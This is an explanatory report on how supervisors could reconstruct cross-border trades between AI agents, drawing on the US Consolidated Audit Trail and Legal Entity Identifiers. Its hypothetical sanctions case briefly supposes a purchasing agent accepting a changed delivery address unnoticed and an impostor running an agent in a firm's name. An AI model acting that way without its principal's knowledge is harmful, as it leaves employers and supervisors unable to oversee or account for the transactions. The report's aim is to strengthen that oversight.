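# Audit trails for transactions between AI agents in different countries

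## What a supervisor must reconstruct when two AI agents trade across a border

An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which someone who was not present can reconstruct what happened. Financial firms have long kept such records for auditors, courts and supervisors (public authorities with legal power to examine firms or transactions, such as a securities regulator or a sanctions office). Most of these records are designed on the assumption that a person, or a program following fixed rules, placed each order. AI agents weaken that assumption. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a series of actions, such as ordering or paying, with little or no human approval of each one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software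 carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans the next step. When agents in different countries trade with each other, the evidence ends up with half a dozen or more companies, under several legal systems.

### A hypothetical purchase

In a hypothetical transaction, a manufacturer in Germany buys parts through an AI agent that runs on a US cloud company's servers. In March, the agent finds a supplier in Singapore whose sales are handled by another AI agent. The agents exchange messages about price, quantity and delivery and agree on a batch of components for $48,000, which the purchasing agent pays. No employee at either company reads the messages. Seven months later, a US authority suspects that the components went to a buyer with whom US sanctions prohibit dealings.

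The payment could have been made through banks or in stablecoins. In the bank variant, the German firm's bank sends the dollars through a US correspondent bank (a bank that holds accounts for foreign banks and makes payments on their behalf) to the supplier's bank in Singapore. In the stablecoin variant, the agent sends 48,000 digital tokens without needing a bank as an intermediary. The issuer promises to redeem each token for one dollar, and the tokens move from one address to another on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies.

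Several explanations fit the suspicion. The German firm may have meant to resell the parts to the sanctioned buyer all along. The sales agent may have proposed a new delivery address halfway through the negotiation, and the purchasing agent may have accepted it without anyone at the firm noticing. Or an outsider may have run an agent in the manufacturer's name. The authority can't determine which of these happened from the payment alone, because it looks the same in every case.

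The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use. The German manufacturer is both, but the roles can be split. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation behind a worldwide system of company identifiers, describes a payment company that licenses an agent from a developer and runs it for a corporate customer. There the customer is the principal and the payment company is the deployer, so a supervisor who questions only the customer will probably miss the logs. Another company, the model provider, supplies the AI model on which the agent runs.

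### Agent payments already in use

Visa and Mastercard have processed transactions initiated by AI agents for real customers since December 2025, according to GLEIF, a foundation that has a stake in the matter because it proposes its own identifier as part of the remedy. However, the German Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026) described the market share of such payments as low in September 2026, with many of the first live applications still in pilot or test phases. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, also called adoption early.

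Most of this activity is consumer shopping, so a $48,000 order between two firms is somewhat ahead of common practice. But Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects business purchasing to suit agents well because firms buy the same things repeatedly, from approved suppliers and within budgets, and an agent can work inside such rules. He added that agents could negotiate terms with suppliers. *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce* (Daly, 2026) reports these remarks from a speech in late September 2026. The stablecoin variant also has commercial backers. Heath Tarbert of Circle, which issues a stablecoin, told a US House committee on 2 September 2026 that agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. Lawmakers responded by pressing the company on identity controls, according to *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026).

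Financial regulators have started to ask who is responsible for these payments. According to Waller, whom Daly quotes, the question that needs proof has shifted from whether the buyer may make the payment to whether the buyer authorized the agent to make it. On 16 November 2026, a second Federal Reserve governor, Michael Barr, said large banks report that agents are trying to act inside retail customers' accounts, and that the banks cannot always verify whose agents they are or whether the customer agreed. Barr gave no count of affected accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the speech, *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026).

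Liability is less in doubt than one might expect. Ian Phoenix of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority said that a firm's board and senior managers remain accountable however much autonomy they give an agent, according to GFTN's *The Governance of Agentic AI and Frontier Models in Financial Services*. GLEIF takes a similar view of the law in general, arguing that existing rules can allocate responsibility but firms lack a practical way to show who delegated what to whom. If that is right, what is missing is mostly evidence. The Bundesbank, however, counts unclear liability among the risks.

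### Five questions

For the purchase of the components, the US authority would need answers to these questions:

1. Which legal entities stood behind the two agents?
2. What did each agent have permission to do?
3. What messages did the agents exchange and what actions did they take, in what order?
4. What money moved, when, and between whom?
5. Which authority may see each of the records that answer the other questions?

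Identifying the legal entities behind a trade is difficult because an agent can present any name. In March, the Singapore supplier's software had to decide whether to accept the name it was given. Stephen T, an individual who answered a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities), raised this as a gap in the board's draft, which treated agents mainly as tools that a bank deploys itself. The response said banks will also have to trace agents arriving from outside to an accountable principal. Tracing becomes harder with time, since GLEIF expects agents to work in groups, on sub-tasks, with short lifespans. The purchasing agent may have run for only an afternoon and may no longer exist by October, when the authority tries to find its owner.

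An agent's permission is defined by the limits its user sets. The Bundesbank compares these limits to a direct-debit mandate, the standing consent that lets a company collect money from a customer's account. The user sets, for example, a maximum amount and the permitted means of payment, and the agent pays within those limits without asking again. Payment companies now put such limits into signed, machine-readable mandates. The authority needs the version that was in force in March. If a firm changes its agent's limits every week and keeps only the current ones, it can't show whether a $48,000 order from a new supplier was within the limits or a malfunction.

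An investigator who has a conventional program and its inputs can rerun it and get the same decision. The Bundesbank points out that agents built on language models choose among probable outputs, so their decisions are not always predictable or reproducible. If rerun in October, the purchasing agent might refuse the delivery address it accepted in March. The main evidence of messages and actions is therefore the activity log, a record of the agent's inputs, outputs, messages and tool calls, which nobody can produce afterwards. Establishing the order of events requires both sides' logs. If the clocks behind the German and Singapore logs differ by two seconds, and the agents exchange several messages a second, the timestamps alone won't show whether the new address came before or after the acceptance of the price.

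Supervisors already know how to follow money, at least through banks. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, attributes this to the concentration of financial activity in a few institutions, which can both observe and block transactions. In the bank variant, the US correspondent bank is one of those institutions. In the stablecoin variant, anyone can read the amount, the time and the two addresses on the ledger, but the ledger doesn't name the addresses' owners, so the authority has to find a company that can identify them, such as the exchange where the German firm bought its tokens.

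Neither payment record would settle the suspicion. Banks compare the names of payer and payee with sanctions lists, but here neither name would match because the payment doesn't name the sanctioned buyer. If the real recipient's name or address appeared anywhere, it was in the agents' negotiation or the shipping papers. Stephen T asked when sanctions screening should take place relative to an agent's actions, and this hypothetical purchase suggests that screening at the moment of payment can be too late to identify the real recipient.

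### Who holds the records

The companies below hold the records that bear on these questions. Their countries follow from the hypothetical and two added assumptions: a US provider supplies the purchasing agent's model, and the seller's platform, the site where the sales agent takes orders, operates from Singapore.

| Holder | Country | Records it would probably hold |
|---|---|---|
| German manufacturer, deployer of the purchasing agent | Germany | The agent's permissions, its activity log, the purchase order, the names of responsible staff |
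| Singapore supplier, deployer of the sales agent | Singapore | The sales agent's permissions and log, the invoice, shipping papers |
| Model provider | United States | Text that went into the model and came out of it, for as long as the provider keeps it |
| Cloud company | United States, with servers perhaps in Europe | Logins, network traffic, stored files that the customer may have encrypted |
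| Seller's platform | Singapore | The order, the delivery address, the buyer's account details |
| Banks (bank variant) | Germany, United States, Singapore | Payer, payee, amount, date, payment reference |
| Blockchain (stablecoin variant) | Copies in many countries | Two addresses, amount, time |
| Stablecoin issuer and exchanges (stablecoin variant) | Wherever they operate | Customer names behind some addresses |

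A US authority has its most direct powers over the companies in the United States, but each of them holds only part of the record. The correspondent bank has a record of the payment but not of the negotiation. The model provider may have the purchasing agent's half of the negotiation, mixed in with its other customers' traffic. The fullest records are in Germany and Singapore, where the US authority will usually have to ask a local authority for help. If the payment is made in stablecoins instead, it no longer passes through the only US bank involved, and the stablecoin issuer may or may not be a US company.

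Each deployer can search only its own side of a transaction. Reid and colleagues centre their analysis on this problem, arguing that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls reach, and that the available remedies depend on how much governance the parties share. If both firms trade on a marketplace with agreed rules, its operator can require both agents to record orders in one format, but the open internet has no such operator.

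### Whether a record exists, can be matched and may be shared

A supervisor can use only the records that somebody made and kept. If the German firm deletes its agent's logs after six months, a supervisor who starts investigating in the seventh month can't examine them.

Matching two records requires a join key, which is a value that appears in both. If the supplier's invoice has the number 7731 and the payment reference repeats it, an investigator can connect the invoice to the payment. But if the purchasing agent's log identifies the deal only by a session code that the cloud software generated, only the amount and the approximate time connect the log to the payment record, even if both records are complete. That may be enough to match a single order of $48,000, but it isn't enough when an agent places three hundred similar orders a day.

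An investigator can use hashes to match records held by different firms. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly gives a different one. If a German firm and a Singapore firm each hash their copy of an order and the hashes agree, the copies are identical, and neither firm has had to reveal the text. The investigator can then use the hash to link the two firms' records. A hash can't restore a deleted file, and it hides short or predictable contents poorly, because anyone can hash all the likely values and look for a match.

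A digital signature shows which key signed a message, but not who holds that key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key was used to sign that exact text. A trusted party has to vouch that the key belongs to the German manufacturer, and a thief who copies the agent's key can produce equally valid signatures.

A pseudonym, such as a blockchain address, is a label that stands in for a name. An investigator can link all the transactions that carry the same label, and can identify the person or firm behind them after finding a single record that pairs the label with a name. This helps supervisors but also raises concerns under privacy law. If an agent uses a new address for every purchase, investigators can't link its transactions this way.

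Even if the German log is intact and carries the right invoice number, the US authority may not be able to obtain it lawfully, because it contains employees' personal data or because a blocking law (a national law that forbids handing certain records to a foreign authority, or requires permission first) applies to it. Anyone can read the blockchain entry, but it is nearly useless until somebody attaches names to it. Difficulty in matching records can also make lawful access harder. To ask Germany for the log, the US authority will normally have to explain why it believes that this particular log concerns this particular payment. If the only join key is inside the log, the authority has to make that case without it.

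## The US Consolidated Audit Trail: one database for every stock and option order

US securities regulators also had a matching problem, but it involved stock orders rather than components, and nearly all the records were in one country. The common database, called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), took about fourteen years to go from first proposal to completion. It records each order for US-traded shares and listed options, from the moment a broker receives it until it ends in a trade or a cancellation. Exchanges and brokers submit reports, and software links them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, can query the linked records, as can the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that polices US brokers.

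### The records that came before

For decades the SEC asked brokers about their trades with questionnaires printed on blue paper. An electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s, and this "electronic blue sheet" system still runs. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the system's main limitation: it covers only completed trades, so it omits orders that a trader placed and then withdrew.

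Two other systems did record orders, each for part of the market. A 1996 settlement with the SEC required the National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became FINRA, to build the Order Audit Trail System (OATS) for Nasdaq shares. OATS later expanded to cover all exchange-listed shares. A similar settlement in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to build the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System (COATS). Neither system was much help with a trader who used shares and options together, probably because each began as a remedy for particular misconduct.

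Combining these sources was slow and prone to error because, as the SEC explained in 2016, two data sources can be linked reliably only if they share "key fields" (called join keys in the previous section). If they share no such field, or only a coarse one such as a time rounded to the second, staff have to match records by hand, which delays the investigation.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, much of it within minutes, then recovered most of the loss about as quickly. Shares in a few well-known companies briefly traded at one cent. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published a joint reconstruction nearly five months later, on 30 September. They described how a mutual fund's automated program sold 75,000 stock-index futures contracts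 into an already volatile market, and how selling spread from futures to shares.

The SEC proposed the database on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash. That was too soon for the crash to have been the only reason, though it made the proposal much easier to justify. In the proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), the SEC called the existing audit trails "limited in their scope and effectiveness".

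Nearly five years after the crash, in April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Sarao had paid programmers to adapt trading software so that it kept large sell orders near the market price and moved them away before anyone could accept them. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. The joint reconstruction of 2010 hadn't mentioned him, and how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

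Sarao's case, the best-known prosecution to come out of the crash, is a fairly close precedent for the transactions in this report because his program was in one country and the exchange was in another. But he traded futures on a Chicago exchange. The CAT, which the crash helped to justify, doesn't cover futures, so it would not have recorded his orders.

### Following one order

In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to design the database together. It approved their plan in 2016. FINRA closed OATS in September 2021, once it judged that brokers' reports to the CAT were good enough. On 15 July 2024 the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the CAT was fully in place.

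Firms report an event each time they originate an order, receive one from a customer or another firm, send one to another firm, or change, cancel or execute one. Suppose a customer's AI agent instructs Broker A to buy 1,000 shares at no more than $20 each. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which splits it between two exchanges. The identifiers below are invented and simpler than real ones, and the table leaves out the brokers' reports of the cancellation.

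| Time | Who reports | Event | Identifiers in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker A | Receives the customer's order for 1,000 shares | Order A-17, customer code |
| 10:00:00.040 | Broker A | Sends the order to Broker B | Order A-17, route R-5 |
| 10:00:00.045 | Broker B | Receives the order | Route R-5, order B-88 |
| 10:00:00.060 | Broker B | Sends 600 shares to Exchange X and 400 to Exchange Y | Order B-88, routes R-61 and R-62 |
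| 10:00:00.061 | Exchange X | Receives the order for 600 | Route R-61, order X-301 |
| 10:00:00.062 | Exchange Y | Receives the order for 400 | Route R-62, order Y-9 |
| 10:00:00.070 | Exchange X | Executes 600 shares at $20 | Order X-301, the seller's order |
| 10:02:10.000 | Exchange Y | Cancels the order for 400 | Order Y-9 |

FINRA CAT, the company that operates the database, can start from the trade on Exchange X and work back. Order X-301 arrived by route R-61, which Broker B also reported. Broker B's order B-88 arrived by route R-5, which Broker A also reported, and Broker A's order A-17 carries the customer code. The plan calls this a "daisy chain approach". Once the chain is complete, the software gives all the events the same identifier, so an investigator can retrieve the order's full history with one query. The trade report also identifies the seller's order, so the investigator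 can trace that side in the same way.

No firm needs to know the whole chain. Exchange X doesn't learn who the customer was, and Broker A may not know which exchange filled the order. To link the records, each firm only has to report the identifier it received and the one it passed on. But each link depends on one firm reporting one field correctly. If Broker B leaves out R-5, the database contains the order and the trade without a link between them.

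Brokers also combine several customers' orders into one large order, so a chain has to branch backwards to each customer's order as well as forwards. The rule's definition of the common identifier allows for this. In practice, linking these combined orders has been troublesome enough that the SEC lists it among the requirements it has already changed.

### Codes for customers

A person who places buy orders through one broker and sell orders through another may be manipulating the price, but each broker sees only half the activity. The CAT deals with this by giving a customer the same code at every broker.

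Under a method the SEC accepted in 2020, a broker scrambles an individual's social security number on its own computers and sends only the resulting value. A separate part of the CAT scrambles that value again to produce the final code. Two brokers that start with the same number end up with the same code, and the database never receives the number. Scrambling the number only once would offer little protection, because an attacker would have at most a billion nine-digit numbers to try. This is presumably why a separate system scrambles it again.

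### Clocks and deadlines

Exchanges set clock and time-stamp rules for their members in filings such as one in the Federal Register (2017). The SEC's latest proposal, from November 2026, would make clock standards a direct federal requirement. Most business clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports within one second, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep logs of these checks for at least three years.

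With a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, two brokers' clocks can differ by up to 100 milliseconds while both comply. If Broker A's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and Broker B's runs 50 milliseconds slow, the order in the table appears to reach Broker B 95 milliseconds before Broker A sent it. An investigator can still work out the correct sequence, because the shared route number shows that both records describe the same order, which must have been sent before it arrived. Two orders that different customers sent through different brokers have no such link. If they were a few milliseconds apart, the brokers' time stamps may not show which trader acted first.

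Shared identifiers would also help investigators reconstruct the hypothetical purchase of components. If every message between the two agents included the identifier of the message it answered, investigators could put the negotiation in order even with inaccurate clocks. They would still need accurate clocks to tell whether a message came before or after an event outside the negotiation, such as a change in the purchasing agent's permissions.

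Regulators receive CAT data after a delay. The SEC first proposed that firms report in real time, but the rule it adopted gave them until 8 a.m. on the next trading day (Federal Register, *Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2012). Under the 2016 plan, firms had until the third day to correct errors, and regulators received the corrected and linked data on the fifth, though they could see raw data sooner. An amendment of March 2026 relaxed the processing deadlines further, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The CAT therefore can't stop a crash, but it can help explain one within days, whereas the 2010 reconstruction took months.

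### Ten times the expected volume

The CAT's designers planned for about 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion a year. It took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. Much of the growth seems to come from machines updating prices. By the SEC's count, the median number of option quotes per day rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to about 243.8 billion in March 2025.

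Costs rose too. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a 2025 budget of over $248 million, which excludes what brokers spend on their own reporting.

These figures have been central to complaints about the CAT. The totals are bad, but the cost per event seems to be lower than planned. The 2016 estimate works out at roughly $3.80 per million records, and the 2025 budget at about $1.60 per million events, using 2024 volume. The comparison is rough because a planned record and a reported event may not be quite the same thing. Still, it suggests that most of the overrun came from the volume of data, which the operators didn't control, rather than from a rising cost of handling each item.

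The 2026 budget is about $156 million. Part of the saving comes from the March 2026 amendment, which, according to RegAlert, lets the operators delete data older than three years and drop several reporting requirements, and also caps spending. Three years is short for complex cases. British police arrested Sarao almost five years after the crash, so a comparable investigation of share trading might now begin after the operators have deleted the order records.

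### The dispute over names

The 2016 plan required brokers to report who their customers were, including names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Regulators wanted this so that an investigator looking at suspicious trades before a takeover, for example, could see at once whether the buyers included a relative of someone at the company. Without names in the database, the investigator has to ask each broker in turn and wait, and the request may alert people to the inquiry.

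One of opponents' two objections was that the government shouldn't collect data on the financial activity of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. The plaintiffs in *Davidson v. Atkins*, a class action in a Texas federal court, argue that collecting this data without a warrant is unconstitutional. They also challenge the SEC's authority to require the database. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman since 2025, had himself criticised the CAT as a step into "mass surveillance", according to the trade news service Global Relay.

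The other objection was that the data could be stolen. Chris Iacovella, who heads the American Securities Association, a brokers' trade group, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (quoted in Randall (2026), *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The worry had some basis. In 2016 intruders broke into the SEC's system for company filings and obtained unpublished reports, and Randall mentions a more recent lapse with sensitive data at the agency. Both incidents involved the SEC, whose staff would query the CAT, though neither was a breach of the CAT itself.

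The objectors largely won, in stages. In March 2020 the SEC exempted the exchanges and FINRA from collecting individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it extended the exemption to the names, addresses and years of birth of people in the United States. The order of 13 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), made these exemptions permanent. It also allowed the exchanges and FINRA to remove names and addresses for foreign individuals, legal entities and authorised traders, along with employers' tax numbers and the customer details already in the database. The privacy argument for removing companies' names is much weaker than the argument for removing people's.

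The database still has customer codes, so regulators can see that one unnamed customer traded through four brokers and can follow that customer's orders across all of them. To identify the customer, they now have to ask a broker, through the electronic blue sheets or by a manual request such as an email. A blue-sheet reply includes the customer's name, address, taxpayer number, employer and the date the account was opened. But the blue sheets cover only completed trades, so if a suspected spoofer's orders were all cancelled, investigators would have to make a manual request.

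Regulators lost less in this compromise than the fight over it might suggest. The hard part of an investigation is usually discovering that scattered orders belong together, and regulators can still use the codes to do that. They did lose speed and the ability to search the database by name. Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*, a law firm's summary of the concept release, notes that the SEC has asked whether to replace the blue sheets with a request system built to connect coded trading data to customer details. Such a system would restore much of the lost speed, while brokers would keep customers' names until regulators had a reason to request them.

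### Who pays and who decides

The CAT belongs to 29 exchanges and associations, which run it through a committee. Each exchange has one vote and the SEC has none, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The SEC wrote the requirements, the exchanges managed the system, and brokers were billed for much of the cost. None of them had both a strong reason to hold costs down and the power to do it.

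The cost led to the most damaging lawsuit. On 25 July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's order on how to share the costs. The order had let the exchanges pass all of their share on to brokers, and the court found that the SEC hadn't justified this and had relied on an out-of-date economic analysis. The SEC approved a new funding model on 16 March 2026, and by 24 March the American Securities Association had returned to the same court. In a February letter to Atkins, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) had also raised the possibility of "more limited surveillance approaches".

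In April 2026 the SEC published its concept release, which asked the public about nearly every feature of the system and drew hundreds of comments. Atkins told the operating committee in August that investors and firms mainly wanted the SEC to take more responsibility for managing and funding the CAT (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026). In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the largest trade group for US securities firms, blames the present structure for insular decisions and cost overruns.

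On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to replace Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26, which would require exchanges and brokers to report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a body it designates. Congress would pay for the system out of the federal budget. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. Randall reports that the plan would cut operating costs by more than $100 million a year. That seems high, because the 2026 budget is $156 million and the system would keep collecting nearly everything it does now. The figure may include savings already made. In August, Atkins expected that the transition would probably last until late 2027.

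Iacovella's group, which had warned of government surveillance, welcomed a proposal to give the government direct control of the database. Its support is understandable, since the database no longer holds names and the group's members would stop paying for it. But federal funding could fall short, because the amount of data depends on how busy markets are, while Congress would set the budget each year. The recent savings show that when money is short, operators can keep records for less time and process them more slowly.

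### What a database for agents could borrow

Most gaps in the CAT's coverage are deliberate. It excludes futures and trading on foreign markets. When a foreign broker sends an order to a US broker for its clients, the CAT's record normally ends at the foreign broker, and the SEC has to ask another country's regulator who the clients are.

It also can't show why anyone placed an order. The customer's AI agent doesn't appear in the table above. The reports would be the same if the customer had typed the order by hand, and they don't record what the agent read or which instructions it followed. European Union rules go further by requiring investment firms to report a code for the algorithm responsible for an investment decision. That code would help a supervisor request the right logs, but it wouldn't explain the decision.

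The database also omits most of the conversation before an order. The SEC has already changed the reporting requirements for several areas, including spoken activity on exchange floors and electronic requests for quotes that nobody can act on immediately. This gap is tolerable for shares because most orders are short and complete in themselves. In a purchase of components, the delivery address may have changed during the negotiation, so a database that began with the final order would miss the most important evidence.

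The linking method itself would work well for AI agents. Each company that runs an agent could record the identifier of every message its agent received and sent, and an investigator with access to those records could rebuild the chain even though no company had seen all of it. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, since at $1.60 per million events, recording a purchase with two hundred events would cost a small fraction of a cent. Agents' messages are longer than stock orders, but the database could store hashes of them and leave the text with the companies.

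The legal duty to report would not carry over. Every firm that reports to the CAT is an exchange, FINRA itself or a broker that belongs to one of them, and the SEC can punish those that report badly. A manufacturer in Germany and a parts supplier in Singapore have no regulator in common, and neither needs a licence to let an agent buy or sell components. A rule could apply only to the largest users, like the SEC's separate scheme for large traders. Under that scheme, anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times that in a month, has to register and give brokers an identification number. That would keep the number of reporting companies manageable, but a $48,000 order would fall far below any similar threshold.

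The customer codes would be even harder to copy. They work because brokers can derive them from a number that one government has already given each person. No national number covers both the German firm and the Singapore one, so if each country's system scrambled its own company numbers, the codes would never match. A shared database would need an identifier that both countries already accept, and for companies the closest is the Legal Entity Identifier.

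## The Legal Entity Identifier: naming the organisation behind an agent

The US investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The group had almost 3,000 legal entities in about 50 countries, and other banks had dealt with many of them. One bank's records might have shown a swap with "Lehman Brothers International (Europe)", a loan to "LBIE" and a bond from "Lehman Bros Holdings", each in a separate system with its own customer number. The first two are the same company and the third is its ultimate parent. To find out how much the group owed, the bank's staff had to match every entry to the right company by hand. Supervisors who wanted a total for the whole banking system needed hundreds of firms to do the same, and they couldn't get the results in time to use them.

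The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity worldwide, grew out of this failure. The G20 governments backed the idea in 2011, and in 2014 the Financial Stability Board founded GLEIF to run the system. If both agents in the hypothetical component purchase had quoted their companies' LEIs, and somebody had recorded them, the US authority would know which two companies to ask about. It would still have to find out whether the agents acted for those companies.

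### How the code works

The first four characters of an LEI identify the organisation that issued it, and the last two are check digits. The characters in between contain no information about the company, so it can keep its code when it changes its name or moves. To test a code, software replaces each letter with a number (A with 10, B with 11, up to Z with 35) and divides the resulting number by 97. The remainder must be 1, and this check catches nearly all typing errors.

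The useful information is in a public database. GLEIF accredits competing issuers, including Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange. A company picks one, pays a fee, usually below $100 a year, and supplies its details. The issuer checks these against the local company register and should repeat the check every year, when the company renews. A committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversees GLEIF.

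Level 1 of the database contains details that identify a company, such as its official name and registered address. Level 2 lists its direct and ultimate parent companies. With Level 1, a supervisor in 2008 could have seen that two of the three records above concerned one company, but would have needed Level 2 to add up exposures to the whole group.

Anyone can download both levels for free, so an authority in Washington can look up a German company's LEI without asking anyone in Germany. This is an advantage over the CAT's customer codes, which can't be matched to a name without a broker's help.

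### Three million codes, many out of date

GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) lists 3.1 million active codes at the end of June 2026, a count that includes codes companies have stopped renewing. Only 62% were in good standing, and the other 38%, almost 1.2 million codes, had lapsed. The lapsed share has risen as the system has grown. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reported a share of 26% in the period after new EU trading rules took effect in January 2018.

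A lapsed code still works as a join key because it still refers to the same company. But nobody has checked the entry for more than a year, so the address may be wrong or the company may have closed.

Coverage varies a lot by country. India has about 369,000 codes, the United States 335,000 and Germany 236,000. Germany has more than three million businesses, so fewer than one in ten has an LEI, and the manufacturer in the hypothetical purchase could easily lack one. The renewal rate in Germany is 74.4%, but in China 97.8% of about 101,000 codes have lapsed. LEI Worldwide, a company that sells LEI services, suspects that China issued most of them in a single wave and that few holders ever renewed.

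The ownership data (Level 2) are less informative than the identity data (Level 1). Issuers have fully confirmed the Level 1 details of 87.9% of entities from public sources. GLEIF reports that 99% of entities have supplied Level 2 information about their parents, but 89% report having no direct parent. This is less of a problem than it seems, because GLEIF defines a parent as a company that includes the entity in its consolidated accounts. A family firm owned by two sisters, for example, correctly reports no parent.

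The more serious gaps are in the remaining 11%. About 4% of entities have a direct parent with an LEI, another 4% have a parent without one, and 3% say they can't make the relationship public. Even where the parent has an LEI, issuers have fully confirmed only 51.2% of the direct relationships, while 42.6% are based on the company's own statement.

The accounting definition makes Level 2 data less useful for sanctions checks. The United States blocks dealings with sanctioned persons and with companies in which they together own half or more. These owners are often individuals, whom Level 2 doesn't list.

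### Why traders have codes and most buyers don't

Companies got LEIs mainly because they couldn't trade without them. EU investment firms have to report their transactions to supervisors. Since January 2018, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) has required them to obtain a corporate client's LEI before providing any service that would lead to a report. The industry called this "no LEI, no trade". The number of codes worldwide roughly doubled during 2017 as companies prepared for the rule.

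The same regulation may partly explain the lapsed codes. It requires the reporting firm to keep its own LEI "duly renewed", but the firm only has to obtain and use an LEI for its client. A company that needed a code for one bond purchase in 2018 had little reason to keep paying for it.

Most countries have no comparable rule for payments. A bank can move money with an account number and a name. A company would pay for its LEI, but the benefit would go mostly to investigators and to banks that screen payments. Payment messages can carry an LEI, as the next section describes, but most payers may leave the field empty.

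India is the main exception. Since April 2021 its central bank has required organisations to include LEIs in payments of 500 million rupees (more than $5 million) or above, and has also required codes from large borrowers. The number of Indian codes grew by 49.2% in 2025 (Kech, 2026, writing for GLEIF). LEI Worldwide says India's lapse rate is low because a lapsed code there interferes with a company's banking. So a legal duty can get organisations to obtain and renew codes for payments as well. However, even the Indian rule would not cover a $48,000 order for components.

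### A code for the algorithm

The same regulation requires the algorithm codes that the CAT lacks. The European Commission justified them by saying that a computer algorithm that makes investment decisions may be responsible for market abuse.

Suppose a fund manager runs a program that picks shares for a client without asking the client each time. When the program buys 10,000 shares, the report includes the manager's LEI, the client's LEI and a code for the program, say MOMENTUM-07. A second field identifies the person or program that decided how to execute the order.

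The firm creates these codes itself. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the UK regulator's copy of the rule, requires each code to be unique to one set of program code or one trading strategy, used consistently for that algorithm or version, and never reused for another. If MOMENTUM-07 behaves strangely in March, a supervisor can therefore search for everything it traded in the previous six months and ask the firm for the program's logs.

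Pairing a firm's LEI with the firm's own code for a program is the closest working precedent for naming AI agents in a supervisory record. The LEI identifies the firm and the code identifies the program, so there is no need for a world register of software. The pair is unique even if two firms use the same code, such as MOMENTUM-07, because their LEIs differ.

But two firms that license the same program will probably give it different codes, so a supervisor can't see from the reports that they share it. The rule also covers only decisions made inside the investment firm, for its own account or under a client's standing authority. If a manufacturer's AI agent tells a broker which shares to buy, the agent doesn't appear in the broker's report. When several people or programs influence how an order is executed, the firm reports only the one it considers primarily responsible, so most of a team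 of agents would be left out.

The requirement is still in force. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) considered changing the reporting standard but decided in June 2025 not to propose any changes, according to regalert.today's summary, *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025). A year later, ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) recommended replacing three overlapping reporting systems with one, which could be running in the second half of 2031. Until then, ESMA wants supervisors to stop prioritising a short list of optional fields. The algorithm fields aren't on that list, but ESMA hasn't yet decided which fields the new system will contain.

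The UK kept the EU rule when it left, and has new rules that start on 3 April 2028. The FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026) requires trading venues to keep order records for at least five years, including the algorithm responsible for each decision, even when the firm behind the order doesn't have to file its own transaction reports. But when a person made the decision, venues will be able to enter a new code, NPEX, which shows this without identifying the person, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026).

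### From a company to its agent

An LEI is public, so anyone can quote one. An outsider who wanted to run an agent in the German manufacturer's name could copy its code from the database in a few seconds. GLEIF's remedy is the verifiable LEI (vLEI), a digitally signed credential that proves a person or a piece of software acts for the entity with a given LEI. Each credential depends on the one above it:

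1. GLEIF approves a company as a qualified issuer and signs a credential for it. GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* counts six qualified issuers that joined during that year.
2. The qualified issuer checks the manufacturer's LEI and the people who claim to represent it, then signs a credential that links the LEI to a digital identifier under the manufacturer's control.
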